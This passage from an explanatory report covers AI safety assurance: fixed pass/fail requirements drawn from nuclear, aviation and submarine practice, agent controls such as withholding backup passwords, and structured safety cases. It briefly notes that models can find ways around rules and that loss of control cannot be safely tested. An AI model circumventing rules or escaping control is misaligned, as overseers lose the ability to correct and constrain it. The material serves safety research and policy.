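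Engineers can also set pass-or-fail requirements for a system to survive particular conditions, however unlikely. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine such requirements with probability estimates. A reactor's designers must show that emergency cooling would protect the core if a large pipe broke at the same time as the worst single failure of a safety system. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the most critical point of take-off.

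The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull measurements and material records, so probabilistic estimates do not count towards certification.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that their systems cannot cause them. They acknowledge that such proof is not possible for current models. Engineers have no finite list of accidents to design against, models can find ways around rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. The paper therefore calls for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

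Some fixed requirements are possible now for the ordinary software and hardware around a model. A company can withhold the password for its backups from an agent, or require two people to approve any large payment, and inspectors can check both. But meeting a requirement shows only that a system withstands the conditions it specifies. Fukushima had a design requirement for tsunamis, but the wave that hit it was more than twice the height specified. A mathematical proof of safety would also depend on its assumptions about the world, so Ord and colleagues' formula would still apply to it.

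### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and considers what could defeat it. Risk estimates, test results, proofs and fixed requirements can all serve as evidence. Anthropic's argument for its "low" risk rating has much the same form.

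A safety case shows reviewers why a developer believes a system is safe and where the argument might fail, so they can judge the chance of a flaw more easily than from a probability alone. But confidence falls quickly when an argument depends on many claims. If it needs eight claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, reviewers would need to be 99.4% sure of each claim.

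A safety case does not replace a search for scenarios. Touzet and colleagues point out that people writing a safety case look for the evidence they need to support a claim of safety, not for every route to disaster. These writers may also replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. For example, a developer might replace "this model will not help with an attack" with "this model fails these hacking tests". A convincing safety case can then draw attention away from dangers it doesn't mention.

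Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to release a finished model. In established practice, engineers start the case when design begins and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. If developers write the case at the end, it can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision they have already made. To counter this, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends that the people writing the case try to show that the system is unsafe.
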